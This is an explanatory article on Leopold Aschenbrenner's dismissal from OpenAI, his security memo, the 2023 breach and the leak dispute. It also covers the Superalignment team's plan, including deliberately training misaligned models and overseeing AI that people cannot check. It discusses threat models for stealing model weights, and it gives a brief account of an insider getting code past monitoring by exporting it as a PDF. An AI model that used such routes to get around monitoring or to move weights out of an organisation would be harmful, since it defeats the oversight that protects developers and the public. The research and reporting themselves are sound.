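# Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal from OpenAI and his memo on security against state theft

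## The people, the company and the undisputed events

Leopold Aschenbrenner is a German-born AI researcher and investor who worked at OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, from 2023 until it fired him in April 2024. He wrote an internal memo arguing that OpenAI did too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its technology, and sent it to board members. He says the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. Goldman (2025) reported in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* that OpenAI says it fired him for leaking internal information and that his security warnings did not lead to the dismissal.

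Neither the memo nor the company's file on the dismissal is known to be public, so much of the story rests on one side's word. Aschenbrenner's account comes mostly from a long conversation that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *Leopold Aschenbrenner* in June 2024. Patel introduced him as a friend, and Aschenbrenner had something to promote, since he was releasing a series of essays that same day and starting an investment firm. These are reasons for caution, but they don't make his account false.

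### Aschenbrenner before April 2024

Aschenbrenner grew up in Germany, the son of two doctors. He entered Columbia University in New York at 15, majored in mathematics, statistics and economics, and graduated in 2021 at 19 as valedictorian, chosen by the faculty from the students with the highest marks. At 17 he won a grant from a programme run by the economist Tyler Cowen, and at about the same age he wrote a paper on economic growth and existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe that ends humanity or permanently ruins its future. He also co-founded Columbia's chapter of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Goldman traces Aschenbrenner's next job to that network.

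In February 2022 Aschenbrenner joined the FTX Future Fund, a charity that Sam Bankman-Fried financed from his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. Its team of four planned to give away billions of dollars, with AI and biosecurity among its main causes. The team resigned that November, when FTX went bankrupt and it emerged that Bankman-Fried had taken customers' money. Goldman writes that there is no evidence anyone at the fund knew. Aschenbrenner told Patel that by the end he was on bad terms with Bankman-Fried because he had criticised some biosecurity grants as poor value. He concluded that people should pay attention to the character of those they work for, including successful chief executives.

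He joined OpenAI within months. The exact date is unclear, but three pieces of evidence point to a start between April and early July 2023. OpenAI told the New York Times that, before he arrived, it had dealt with an intrusion into its messaging systems, which it disclosed to staff in April 2023. His name appears on the 5 July 2023 post that launched his team. And he says OpenAI dismissed him just before his "cliff", when an employee's first shares vest, which at most start-ups is a year after hiring.

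Sources describe his job differently. The New York Times, in a report that the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), calls him a technical program manager, which normally means someone who organises technical projects. Goldman calls him a researcher. Both descriptions can be true, since he and eleven others wrote the team's December 2023 paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which tested whether a stronger model trained on a weak model's imperfect answers can outperform the weak model. Matt Knight, the head of security, was responsible for protecting the company from theft, so Aschenbrenner was judging another department's work in his memo.

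Colleagues' memories of him differ. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who spent two years at OpenAI, told Goldman that his proposal to mark ChatGPT's output so that readers could identify it as machine-written was languishing until Aschenbrenner announced that he would take responsibility for pushing it. A current OpenAI researcher remembered someone who would "piss off the higher-ups" to a degree the researcher found alarming, and a former employee called him a bit abrasive. Aschenbrenner concedes that he could have been more diplomatic, and says that OpenAI promoted him a few months before it fired him. These accounts describe the same habit, which could have led him both to write a memo about another department's work and to make enemies by doing so.

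### The Superalignment team

Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on how to steer and control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said it could not yet do this, and its *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set the goal of finding a way within four years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend).

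Developers at the time relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind of answer they rated highly. This works only while the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. In his interview with Patel, Aschenbrenner gave the example of a model that produces a million lines of complex code. No rater can tell whether the code does something harmful, so the ratings no longer provide the information needed for training.

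OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then use a lot of computing power to multiply its work. To get there, the team would use AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, and would study how far control carries over to tasks nobody can check. It would search automatically for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside the model. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them.

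OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured up to July 2023, spread over four years. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the company never allocated it.

Protection against theft was not part of this programme, but Aschenbrenner thought that a company that failed to prevent theft would undermine its own alignment research. He argued to Patel that if the United States were years ahead of China in AI, its developers would have time to stop and get safety right. If China stole the technology and the two sides were only months apart, neither could pause, and a safety team's results might arrive too late for anyone to use. The argument depends on his belief that AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can) might arrive by about 2027, and it is far less urgent for someone who expects AGI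 in 2050.

### A board with a duty to the mission

In 2023, the directors at the top of OpenAI were directors of a charity, whereas most companies' directors look after the shareholders. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that the nonprofit kept control when it created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. OpenAI reorganised both bodies in October 2025.

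The operating agreement of OpenAI's subsidiary explicitly put the duty to the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, part of a campaign against OpenAI's later restructuring, quotes this agreement and the charitable purpose in the articles of incorporation. It also describes a special fiduciary duty, a legal duty of loyalty, to the nonprofit's beneficiaries. Although the letter is partisan, the wording it quotes is OpenAI's own, and OpenAI says its paperwork for employees and investors has opened with a similar notice since 2019.

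An employee who believed that a foreign government could steal the company's most important work might well conclude that the directors were the people to tell, since whether AGI benefits everyone depends partly on who controls it. OpenAI's management also seems to have considered security a matter for the directors, because it told them about the 2023 intrusion, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser copy of the Times report. Patel raised the objection to Aschenbrenner that he had gone outside the regular chain of command. Patel granted that this objection might have some merit, but argued that directors cannot hold a company to its mission without relevant information. He is right that they need it, but that need does not by itself settle whether an employee may write to directors directly or should first exhaust the routes below them.

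In the autumn of 2023, OpenAI's board had six members: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president, who chaired it; Sutskever, who co-led Aschenbrenner's team; and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Aschenbrenner told Patel only that he had shared the memo with "a couple of" board members.

On 17 November 2023 that board removed Altman, stating that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it, and Brockman resigned the same day. On the 20th, 745 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board stepped down. Among them was Sutskever, who had voted for the removal and now apologised for his part in it. Altman was back as chief executive by the 22nd, under an interim board of Bret Taylor, Lawrence Summers and D'Angelo. In March 2024 an outside law firm's investigation concluded that his conduct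 had not required his removal, and he rejoined the board alongside three new members. Aschenbrenner says that he was one of the few who did not sign the letter, despite pressure to do so. He thought the directors had lost too much trust to stay, but objected that the letter did not call for an independent board. By the time OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner, Altman and D'Angelo were the only members left from the board of six, so any other director who had received his memo before November no longer had a vote.

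### Weights, secrets and the kind of thief

A thief can steal two things from an AI company. The first is a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Training them takes months and enormous sums of money, but the result is a file, and anyone who copies it can run the model, given enough suitable chips. The trade publication SecurityWeek points out that an advanced intruder can copy the weights and leave without altering anything, so the owner may never find out.

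The second is algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods for building better models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, from the American research institute RAND, describes them as spread over source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads, and notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to give some of them away. A company can keep its weights in one guarded place, but it can confine what its researchers know only by stopping them from talking to one another, and then they get little done. According to the Times's sources, in the copy that ran as The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), the intruder of early 2023 took details from an employees' discussion forum but never reached the systems where OpenAI builds its models, so he stole secrets but no weights.

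Aschenbrenner thought that whether it was worse to lose model weights or algorithmic secrets depended on when they were stolen. He told Patel that it would not matter much if China copied GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, because it was still far from AGI. Stolen weights would become decisive once the model was a superintelligence, because the thief would then have a finished copy of the weapon. He still wanted work on protecting weights to begin at once, since defences against a determined state take years to build. For the present, he thought people underrated the importance of the algorithmic secrets.

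He based this on an estimate that better methods improve AI by about half an order of magnitude (a factor of about 3.2) a year, so that each year a developer gets the same result from roughly a third of the computing power. A lead of n years in methods is then worth a computing cluster 10^(n/2) times larger, which is ten times for two years, about thirty for three and a hundred for four. A rival that stole the methods would erase that advantage within hours. The calculation depends on the rate he assumes, and on the rival otherwise staying that many years behind.

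Patel asked why Chinese researchers would not find the key idea themselves if it fits on the back of a napkin, and what there is to copy if it lies in the intuitions of a few gifted people. Aschenbrenner replied that the basic approach is quick to communicate, but that many details also matter, as does the practical engineering of very large training runs, which he expected China to master unaided. Asked why China could manage the engineering but not the new idea, he said he didn't know, and told a story from the Second World War. German physicists wrongly concluded from bad measurements that graphite would not work in a reactor, and turned to heavy water. Enrico Fermi had measurements showing that graphite would work, and colleagues persuaded him, against his will, not to publish them. The story shows that withholding one result can set a rival back by years, but not how often this happens,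 so it only partly answers Patel's objection.

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND built their 2024 report on securing model weights around the idea that a defence has to fit the attacker. They identified 38 distinct ways of attacking weights and set out five security levels, from a defence against opportunists to one against the most capable states. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the levels in plain terms: the first holds off amateurs, the third deals with advanced criminal gangs or insiders, and the fifth is for a company that is the priority target of a nation-state.

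Attackers at the top of that scale differ from those at the bottom in more than skill. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a proposed set of requirements for the fifth level, describes them as having extensive resources, state-level infrastructure and expertise years ahead of anything public. A lone hacker tends to exploit a mistake and move on, while a government that wants one company's work can keep a staff on the task for years and seek help from insiders. Insider theft need not be sophisticated. Aschenbrenner cited an indictment over AI code that a man had stolen and taken to China. By Aschenbrenner's account, the man got past the monitoring by copying the code into Apple's Notes app and exporting it as a PDF. A company may therefore be safe from most would-be thieves and still be vulnerable to state theft, the danger Aschenbrenner wrote about.

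### Dates that neither side disputes

OpenAI and Aschenbrenner disagree far more about the reasons for his dismissal than about the dates of events. Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May 2024 and Leike followed almost immediately, as Hetzner (2024) reported in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*. OpenAI dissolved their team the same month. SecurityWeek dates the Patel interview to 4 June.

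| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2023, by early July | Aschenbrenner joins OpenAI |
| 5 July 2023 | OpenAI announces the Superalignment team |
| 17 November 2023 | The board removes Altman as chief executive |
| 20 November 2023 | Most employees sign a letter threatening to resign unless the board does |
| 22 November 2023 | Altman is back as chief executive, under a new interim board |
| March 2024 | Altman rejoins the board |
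| April 2024 | OpenAI fires Aschenbrenner |
| 14 May 2024 | Sutskever and Leike announce that they are leaving |
| 4 June 2024 | Patel publishes the interview in which Aschenbrenner gives his account |
| 4 July 2024 | The New York Times reveals the early-2023 intrusion and reports on the security memo |

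## The memo, the incident and the warning from HR

Aschenbrenner wrote the security memo in 2023, during his first nine months at OpenAI. In his interview with Patel, he described the company's security as "egregiously insufficient to protect against the theft of model weights or key algorithmic secrets" by foreign actors. He showed the memo to a few colleagues and a couple of the company's leaders, and says most of them called it helpful.

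He has said almost nothing else about its contents. According to the New York Times report that The Star reprinted, he argued that OpenAI was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. The Times did not say whether its reporters had read the memo. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI did not reveal security breach in 2023*, a summary of the Times report, adds that he called for protective measures but does not name them.

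It is hard to judge the leaders' reaction without knowing the memo's contents in more detail. If Aschenbrenner listed particular weaknesses, the security department could have fixed them or explained why they didn't matter. If he mostly argued that AGI was close and that China would try to steal it, the leaders were judging a forecast, and some of them might have found the memo helpful without wanting to spend much money acting on it.

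### The argument he published in 2024

The closest public statement of his case is *Lock Down the Labs*, the security chapter of *Situational Awareness*, the essay series he released in June 2024. It is an imperfect guide to the memo because he wrote it for the public after OpenAI had fired him, and aimed it at all the leading American AI companies. Some of its evidence, such as the arrest of the man who took AI code from Google, dates from 2024, so it cannot have been in the 2023 memo. But he distinguished between weights and algorithmic secrets in both, and a former colleague told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had previewed the essay's themes in a talk at a company-wide meeting, so he was making at least some of these arguments inside OpenAI.

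Aschenbrenner starts by listing what governments or weaker attackers have already done. They have taken over iPhones knowing only the phone number, got into a nuclear weapons programme whose computers had no outside connection, altered Google's source code, and copied 22 million security clearance files from the US government. He concludes that an intelligence service that made AI its top priority would get past a start-up's defences. The list is good evidence of what such services can do, but not that one had entered OpenAI. On that point he quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who says he assumes that China already downloads American AI research every night.

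He then writes that at the AI companies, thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with hardly any background checks and little attempt to limit people to what they needed to know. Companies kept material on commercial online services that he considered easy to hack. Researchers talked about their work at parties in San Francisco, and outsiders could look in through office windows. By his account, even Google DeepMind, which he thought might have the best security, admitted to being at level 0 on a scale where level 4 gives a company some chance against the most capable states. He doesn't say which of the other failings he had seen at OpenAI.

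Aschenbrenner thought security was urgent because he expected the companies to discover the key methods for AGI within 12 to 24 months, by June 2026 at the latest, and to leak them to China almost at once. The theft of model weights would matter later, but defending against it would take years because it required new hardware and differently designed data centres. If a company neglected this work, then when it was close to superintelligence it would have to choose between pressing on, with theft likely, and waiting for its defences while rivals caught up. He worried most about the theft of a model that could do AI research by itself, because China could use it to improve its own AI and eliminate a lead of years.

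He asked for remedies at two levels. The cheaper ones resemble the practice of quantitative trading firms, where, as people in the business told him, an hour's conversation could give away a firm's whole advantage, and which nevertheless keep their secrets. He guessed that only a few dozen people at a company need the details of any one breakthrough, so the company could vet and monitor those people closely. Against a state making an all-out effort he wanted far more:

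- data centres with no outside network connection, guarded like military bases
- researchers working in sealed rooms of the kind governments use for classified material
- security clearances, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave the job
- approval from several people before anyone runs any code
- regular attempts by the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, to break in.

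Aschenbrenner thought companies could not protect model weights from state theft on their own. An unnamed security expert had told him that even after a private crash programme to improve security, China would probably still get the weights if it made stealing them its first priority, and that bringing the chance below 10% would take something close to a government project.

Aschenbrenner answers the objection that such measures slow research down by calling it a collective action problem. A company that accepts a 10% slowdown falls behind its competitors, so none of them wants to move first. But he argues that the United States would do better to keep a lead that grows at 90% of the speed than to have everything stolen. This comparison is lopsided because it assumes near-perfect protection in one case and total loss in the other. If a measure slows research by 10% and stops half the leaks,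 whether it is worthwhile depends on how much the other half would help a rival, which he does not estimate.

He also argues that American companies can't make up for theft just by innovating faster. He says China may be able to build computing clusters more quickly, in which case models as good as America's would be enough for it to win. And a narrow American lead would still leave no time for safety work, a point he also made to Patel.

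Daniela Amodei, the president of the rival company Anthropic, took a calmer view of theft in June 2024. She told the Times that if someone else owned her company's latest technology, this would probably not do huge harm to society, though it might speed up a bad actor later. Aschenbrenner agreed with her about the weights of that period's models. Her point does not address his worry about methods, because a thief can use a method stolen today to train a much more dangerous model in three years. They disagree about how soon such models will arrive and how much a stolen method would help build them.

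If he already held this view in 2023, that would help explain why he went to the directors. Managers responsible for products and deadlines have a commercial reason to delay security measures that slow the work, while OpenAI's directors had a duty to put the mission first. Aschenbrenner himself says he went to them because an incident alarmed him.

### The intrusion of early 2023

He told Patel that "a major security incident" a few weeks after he first shared the memo prompted him to send it to board members. He did not describe the incident. On 4 July 2024, a month after the interview, the Times revealed the messaging breach and reported that it was the incident he had alluded to.

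The Times relied on two anonymous sources familiar with the breach. The intruder copied details about the design of OpenAI's technology from the employees' forum. He did not reach the systems that hold the models or, according to CryptoSlate, any code. Executives told staff about the breach at a meeting in the San Francisco offices in April 2023, and Newser's *OpenAI Kept Mum After Hacker Stole Its Secrets* reports that they also told board members that month. Newser dates the intrusion to April, but the Times gives April only as the month employees heard of it.

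The executives did not tell the public about the breach because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not consider it a threat to national security, because they believed the intruder was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. They did not report the breach to the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

These reasons are weaker than they look. OpenAI had no need to warn its customers if their data was safe, but that has no bearing on the value of the research the intruder stole. A private individual could also sell that research or give it away. The executives may well have been right about who he was, but OpenAI has not published its reasons for thinking so, and it did not ask the FBI, which could have compared the intrusion with what it knew about foreign hackers.

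However, the loss may have been small. Blaze Media's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets in 2023, raising questions about foreign actors hacking*, citing the technology site TechCrunch, calls it minor compared with the unfinished models, internal systems and secret plans that the intruder could have reached. Employees' messages might have contained a valuable method or only casual talk about one, and outsiders can't tell which without reading them.

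The news made some employees fear that China could do what this intruder had done. Others questioned how seriously the company took security, and the news exposed disagreements among the staff about the dangers of AI. If OpenAI's dates are right, Aschenbrenner joined an argument about foreign theft that had begun before he arrived.

Many outlets have repeated the story, including Reuters the next day in *OpenAI's internal AI details stolen in 2023 breach, NYT reports* (2024), but they all rely on the Times and its two sources. OpenAI's reply is better confirmation, because the company acknowledged an incident and disputed only Aschenbrenner's description of it. The Times was suing OpenAI over copyright when it published the report, and it disclosed this to readers.

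### Whether this was the incident he meant

The Times reported that Aschenbrenner sent his memo to the board after the breach, which does not contradict his account, since he could have written it earlier. Other outlets changed his order of events. Hindustan Times' *Ex-OpenAI employee on why he was fired*, which appeared before the Times report, placed the writing of the memo after the incident. The order affects how much credit he deserves, because a memo written before the incident would have warned of a weakness and soon gained some support from events, while one written afterwards would have been a reaction to something the whole company had seen.

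OpenAI's reply to the Times presents a bigger difficulty. Its spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, said that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they "did not lead to his separation". She added that OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims, including his account of its security and of this incident, "which we addressed and shared with our board before he joined the company". Blaze Media and CryptoSlate both print this last remark, but The Star's copy of the Times report omits it, so its readers had no sign of a problem with the dates.

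If she was right, Aschenbrenner cannot have written a memo about OpenAI's security a few weeks before the messaging breach, because he did not yet work there. Either his order of events or OpenAI's statement about when he joined must be wrong, or he and the Times were describing different incidents.

His start date supports OpenAI on the second point. If the breach came a few weeks after his memo, he must have been working at OpenAI by March 2023. A normal one-year cliff would then have passed before the company fired him in April 2024, but he told Patel that he left "right before my cliff". This evidence comes from Aschenbrenner, who had no reason to help OpenAI's case. The argument would fail only if his cliff was longer than a year.

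A footnote in Patel's transcript adds to the doubt. The words about a major security incident once carried a link, but according to the footnote, the linked item "was not the major security incident Leopold was referring to". The footnote doesn't identify the linked item or the incident he meant. The link could have led to the Times report, but only if someone added it at least a month after the interview came out. It could equally have led to another incident that was already public in June 2024.

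The simplest explanation that fits his words is that a second incident took place later in 2023, and that neither he nor OpenAI has described it publicly. At least two serious incidents in one year would make his alarm easier to understand, but his word is the only evidence for the second.

It is also possible that he meant the messaging breach and described it loosely. OpenAI told its staff about the breach before he joined, so he could have first heard of it months later, after writing the memo, and been as shocked as if it were new. But he told Patel that the incident "occurred" a few weeks after he shared the memo, not that he learned of it then. He may instead have confused the order of events, speaking from memory several months later. The footnote makes a second incident only somewhat more likely than either of these explanations.

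This uncertainty also weakens OpenAI's rebuttal. Bourgeois was answering questions about the messaging breach, and her remark about the dates counts against Aschenbrenner only if he meant that incident. She did not rule out another. If he did mean the messaging breach, the directors already knew about it when they received his memo, and he could have added only his opinion of what it showed about the company's defences. A date for the memo or the HR warning would help considerably to settle the matter, but neither side has given one.

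### The board's questions and the warning

The best supported part of Aschenbrenner's story is that he took his concerns to the board, because OpenAI has in effect confirmed it. *Ex-OpenAI Employee Reveals Reason For Getting Fired* (NDTV, 2024) reports that a spokesperson told Business Insider in June 2024 that the issues he had raised internally and with the board were not the reasons for his dismissal.

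It is less clear who received the memo and when. Aschenbrenner says he sent it to "a couple of" board members, while the Times wrote that it went to the board of directors. If he sent it before 17 November 2023, one recipient could have been Sutskever, who led Aschenbrenner's team, and sending it to him would hardly have counted as going over anyone's head. If he sent it after Altman's return, it went to an interim board that had just taken over from directors who had tried to remove Altman, and managers may have been more sensitive about what reached the board.

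Days later, Aschenbrenner says, it became very clear to him that the company's leaders were unhappy that he had shared the memo with the board. "Apparently, the board hassled leadership about security," he told Patel. The word "apparently" suggests that he heard this secondhand. If it is true, the directors were doing their job by questioning managers about a warning they had received.

The leaders' anger has more than one possible explanation. By Aschenbrenner's account, most colleagues who saw the memo had called it helpful, and only the audience had changed since then. This suggests that the leaders objected to his sharing it with directors, perhaps because they didn't want directors looking into the matter. But they could also have resented that a new employee from another department gave directors his view of the company's security before Matt Knight, who was responsible for it, could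 give his. Aschenbrenner doesn't name the leaders who praised the memo or those who were angry about it, so they may have been different people.

He then received what he calls an official warning from the human resources department (HR) for sharing the memo with the board. He says the HR employee told him that worrying about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party was racist and unconstructive. If his account is correct, HR mixed a complaint about whom he sent the memo to with a complaint about its subject. A company can restrict who writes to directors without considering the fear of Chinese spying a prejudice.

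Aschenbrenner is the only source for both the warning and the remark. He does not name the person or say whether the remark was put in writing. In its published replies, OpenAI disagrees in general terms with many of his claims but mentions neither the warning nor the remark. Transformer, in *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, reported the warning within days of the interview but not the remark. It asked OpenAI for comment and got no answer.

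The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *OpenAI #8*, accepted Aschenbrenner's account of the remark and called both parts of it absurd. If that account is accurate and the memo contained nothing more provocative than a fear of Chinese espionage, he is right, because worrying about a government's intelligence service is different from judging people by their ancestry.

But the HR employee may have had a narrower objection. The Times noted that federal and California law forbids OpenAI from barring people from working there because of their nationality. Knight told the paper that the company needed "the best and brightest minds", and that this brought some risks it had to work out. A proposal to screen or restrict Chinese employees would have given HR a legal reason to object, and "racist" could be Aschenbrenner's summary of a longer complaint. His 2024 essay goes some way in that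 direction by calling for security clearances, which the United States grants almost exclusively to its own citizens. The text of the memo would show whether he proposed anything similar in 2023.

He accepts some of the blame for how the dispute went, and told Patel that he had raised security repeatedly and had probably been annoying at times. This may explain the word "unconstructive", though it would be odd to punish him formally for that when most early readers of his memo had found it useful.

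It is also unclear how much the HR warning mattered to OpenAI at the time. Transformer places it several months before the firing, and Aschenbrenner says that OpenAI promoted him a few months before the firing, with Sutskever's praise in support. If the promotion came after the warning, the people who approved it either did not know about the warning or did not hold it against him. That would weaken his claim, which OpenAI denies, that the warning led to his firing. If the promotion came first, OpenAI's opinion of him fell quickly, and the quarrel over the memo is an obvious possible cause.

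## The investigation and the reasons given for the firing

The technology news site The Information first reported in April 2024 that OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. It cited one person with knowledge of the situation. Izmailov worked on getting models to reason and, according to Silicon UK, had moved to that work from the Superalignment team. He was also one of Aschenbrenner's co-authors on *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*.

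The Information said it was not clear what either man had leaked. It called Aschenbrenner an ally of Sutskever and noted that the firings were among the first staff changes to become public since Altman regained his board seat in March. Readers could therefore see them as a crackdown on leaks or as retaliation. The Decoder leaned towards the second view, writing that the firings came "after an internal power struggle", and added that neither OpenAI nor Altman had explicitly commented.

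Independent evidence suggests that OpenAI was worried about leaks. Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information* describes months of them, including claims during the November crisis about a secret model called Q*. It also mentions a job advertisement for an "insider risk investigator" that had been online since at least mid-January 2024. This makes it less likely that OpenAI became concerned about leaks only when it wanted to fire Aschenbrenner, but the article does not connect him with any of the leaks it describes.

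The accusation became more serious as other outlets repeated it. Gizmodo, citing The Information, wrote that both men had leaked to journalists. The Information's opening paragraphs mention leaking but not journalists, and Aschenbrenner says that in his case OpenAI meant a document he had shown to three researchers. Most people who hear that an employee leaked will assume he went to the press, so the word made the charge sound worse than the one he describes.

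### The lawyer's questions and the search of his files

Everything known about the investigation itself comes from Aschenbrenner's interview with Patel, recorded soon after Sutskever and Leike resigned in mid-May. He was recalling events about a month old, so his memory of the firing should be better than his memory of the security memo, which he had written the year before.

Aschenbrenner says a lawyer took him aside for a chat that "quickly turned adversarial". The lawyer asked for his views on AI progress and AGI, how much security AGI would need, and whether the government should be involved. The lawyer also asked whether he and the Superalignment team were loyal to the company, and what he had been doing while the board was removing Altman. The investigators then talked to a couple of his colleagues, came back and told him he was fired. They had gone through all his digital files from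 his time at OpenAI, and he says "that's when they found the leak".

If Aschenbrenner has the order of events right, the leak cannot have started the investigation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that OpenAI had gone on a "fishing expedition" for a reason to fire him, but warned readers that they had only one side of the story. Investigators looking for the source of another leak would also have searched files and might have found this document by accident. OpenAI dismissed Izmailov at the same time, which is consistent with a wider search for leakers, but also with a campaign against Sutskever's allies, since Izmailov and Aschenbrenner had both worked on Sutskever's team.

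Aschenbrenner's account has a gap here. He says OpenAI complained that he had at first failed to remember whom he had shared the document with, so someone must have asked him about outside contacts before the company fired him. Perhaps the investigators were already suspicious when they first questioned him, or they questioned him more than once. If they were suspicious from the start, the phrase "fishing expedition" would be unfair.

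Most of the lawyer's questions could belong in a leak inquiry. The document was about preparing for AGI, so the lawyer might have asked Aschenbrenner what he thought about AGI. Company secrets had reached the press during the November crisis, which could explain the interest in what he did that week. A question about the whole research team's loyalty is much harder to connect to who received a document. If the lawyer did ask that, OpenAI was looking into more than confidentiality. However, Aschenbrenner gives only the subjects of the questions, not their wording, and he could have retold a question like "Did you keep to your obligations to the company?" as one about loyalty.

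### The brainstorming document

Aschenbrenner says that after he and others pressed OpenAI to say what he had leaked, it named a paper he had written in 2023 on the preparedness, safety and security measures the company would need on the way to AGI. He spent a day writing it a couple of months after the Superalignment team's launch, so in about September, and then shared it with three outside researchers for feedback.

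Aschenbrenner says he checked the paper for sensitive information before sharing it with the three outside researchers, and removed a mention of a future computing cluster. The paper still contained a link to internal slides, but the link did not work for outsiders, so the researchers never saw them. He shared the paper as an ordinary Google Doc from his OpenAI account, which suggests he was not trying to hide a leak.

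The removed passage helps his case, because it shows that he was trying to protect the company's information. It also shows that he started from a document containing confidential material and relied on his own judgement about what to remove. He and OpenAI disagree about whether he judged correctly.

Aschenbrenner says that when he asked which part was confidential, OpenAI cited a line about "planning for AGI by 2027-2028 and not setting timelines for preparedness". He answers that the team's four-year planning horizon was already public, that Altman said similar things in public all the time, and that he believed Leike had mentioned it on a podcast. Transformer supported his main point, noting that OpenAI had published the four-year goal months before he shared his paper.

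Four years from the July 2023 announcement is July 2027, so the dates match. But a research deadline is not a forecast of AGI, since a team can aim to solve a problem by 2027 as a precaution even if its company expects AGI in 2035. If the line revealed that OpenAI as a whole was planning around AGI in 2027 or 2028, outsiders would have learned a little more from it than from the announcement, and a competitor or an investor might have found it interesting. If it only gave Aschenbrenner's own opinion of what the company should plan for, it revealed no company plan. He describes the document as containing "my ideas", which favours the second possibility, but neither side has published the exact sentence, which would settle the question.

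His answer also addresses only half of the line. The published research goal did not reveal that OpenAI was "not setting timelines for preparedness", if that is what he wrote. This could have been a criticism of the company that outsiders had not heard before. It would have been of little use to a competitor, but it might have embarrassed OpenAI's leaders. An employer can reasonably treat internal planning as confidential even when it is unflattering, but a reader could also reasonably wonder whether the embarrassment was what bothered OpenAI.

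Aschenbrenner says that sharing safety ideas with outside researchers was "totally normal at OpenAI at the time" and happened constantly. Since the firing he has told the story to a few dozen former colleagues, and he says they all reacted with "that's insane". They were reacting to his version, and people who thought OpenAI had a point may not have said so. Still, some of them would have known the company's habits, and if such sharing had been unusual, at least a few should have been less surprised.

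Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, described the rules similarly from the company's side. He was criticising a June 2024 open letter in which AI company employees asked for the right to warn the public, and he did not mention Aschenbrenner. In the passage that thezvi reproduces, Achiam writes that lab leaders had always allowed staff to worry about AGI in public, and he names "just one red line", which was breaking trust by sharing confidential information. Under that rule, Aschenbrenner could tell outsiders that AGI might come by 2027, but not what OpenAI was planning unless the company had already made it public.

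The charge may have been technically correct, but the offence was small if Aschenbrenner describes the document accurately. Three specialists received a paper with no algorithmic secrets in it, and OpenAI has not publicly claimed that the paper went any further or did any harm. If outside feedback was as common as he says, OpenAI would have lost much of its research staff by firing everyone who had done something similar, so it was either unusually strict with him or had some further reason.

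His own views on security weaken his defence. He wanted AI companies to restrict secrets to the people who needed them and to monitor employees closely. A company that did so could not let each researcher decide what to remove from an internal document before sending it out. If OpenAI had adopted the rules he later recommended, he would probably have needed permission to share the paper. But OpenAI's rules were looser in 2023, and it would be unfair to judge him by rules it had not yet introduced.

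### Candour, policy talks and the earlier warning

Aschenbrenner says OpenAI also accused him of being "unforthcoming" during the investigation. He says he acknowledged discussing these ideas with outside researchers but could not at first remember which of them had received the document. The document was more than six months old by then and had taken him a day to write.

This is believable, and he had little to gain by concealing the names, since OpenAI could look up whom he had shared the file with from his work account. By May he could describe the passage he had removed and the dead link, but the investigation may have refreshed his memory. By his account, OpenAI accused him only of not being forthcoming. Being slow to remember is not dishonesty, which employers often treat as worse than the original offence when it occurs in an investigation, because they can't rely on anything else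 the employee tells them.

OpenAI also objected to how he had engaged on policy. He had told a couple of outside researchers, one at a think tank, that he expected AGI to become a government project. OpenAI also cited a private message he had sent to a friendly colleague five or six months earlier. He says he was discussing his view about a government project with many people in the field and thought OpenAI's norms allowed it.

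This complaint concerns leaking only if he also revealed something about OpenAI's plans, since a prediction about governments is not a company secret. OpenAI may have feared that a think tank would mistake his opinion for the company's position. Companies commonly want their policy staff to handle such contacts, but they would normally respond to a first lapse with a reminder. The private message is harder to see as any kind of offence, since he sent it to someone inside the company.

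His policy views were also closely tied to his views on security. In his 2024 essay he argued that companies could not protect their weights against a determined state without something close to a government project. If he already thought so in 2023, OpenAI was objecting to a conclusion that followed from his security warning. A manager could honestly believe the warning had nothing to do with the firing while holding this conclusion against him.

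Aschenbrenner had also received an HR warning for sending the security memo to board members. He says that when OpenAI fired him, it gave the memo as the reason he was fired rather than warned again. When Patel asked whether that meant sharing the memo with the board, he replied that it meant the warning he had received for it. Journalists have often reported a simpler claim. According to Goldman, Aschenbrenner argued that the memo was the real reason for his dismissal. But he told Patel that it was "a major reason" and that the main claim against him was the leak.

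### What OpenAI has said

OpenAI responded to the interview in a June 2024 statement to Business Insider. NDTV reports that the statement covered the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised internally and with the board, and Goldman quotes it as saying that these concerns "did not lead to his separation". OpenAI's spokesperson added that the company shared his commitment to safe AGI but disagreed with "many of the claims he has since made about our work".

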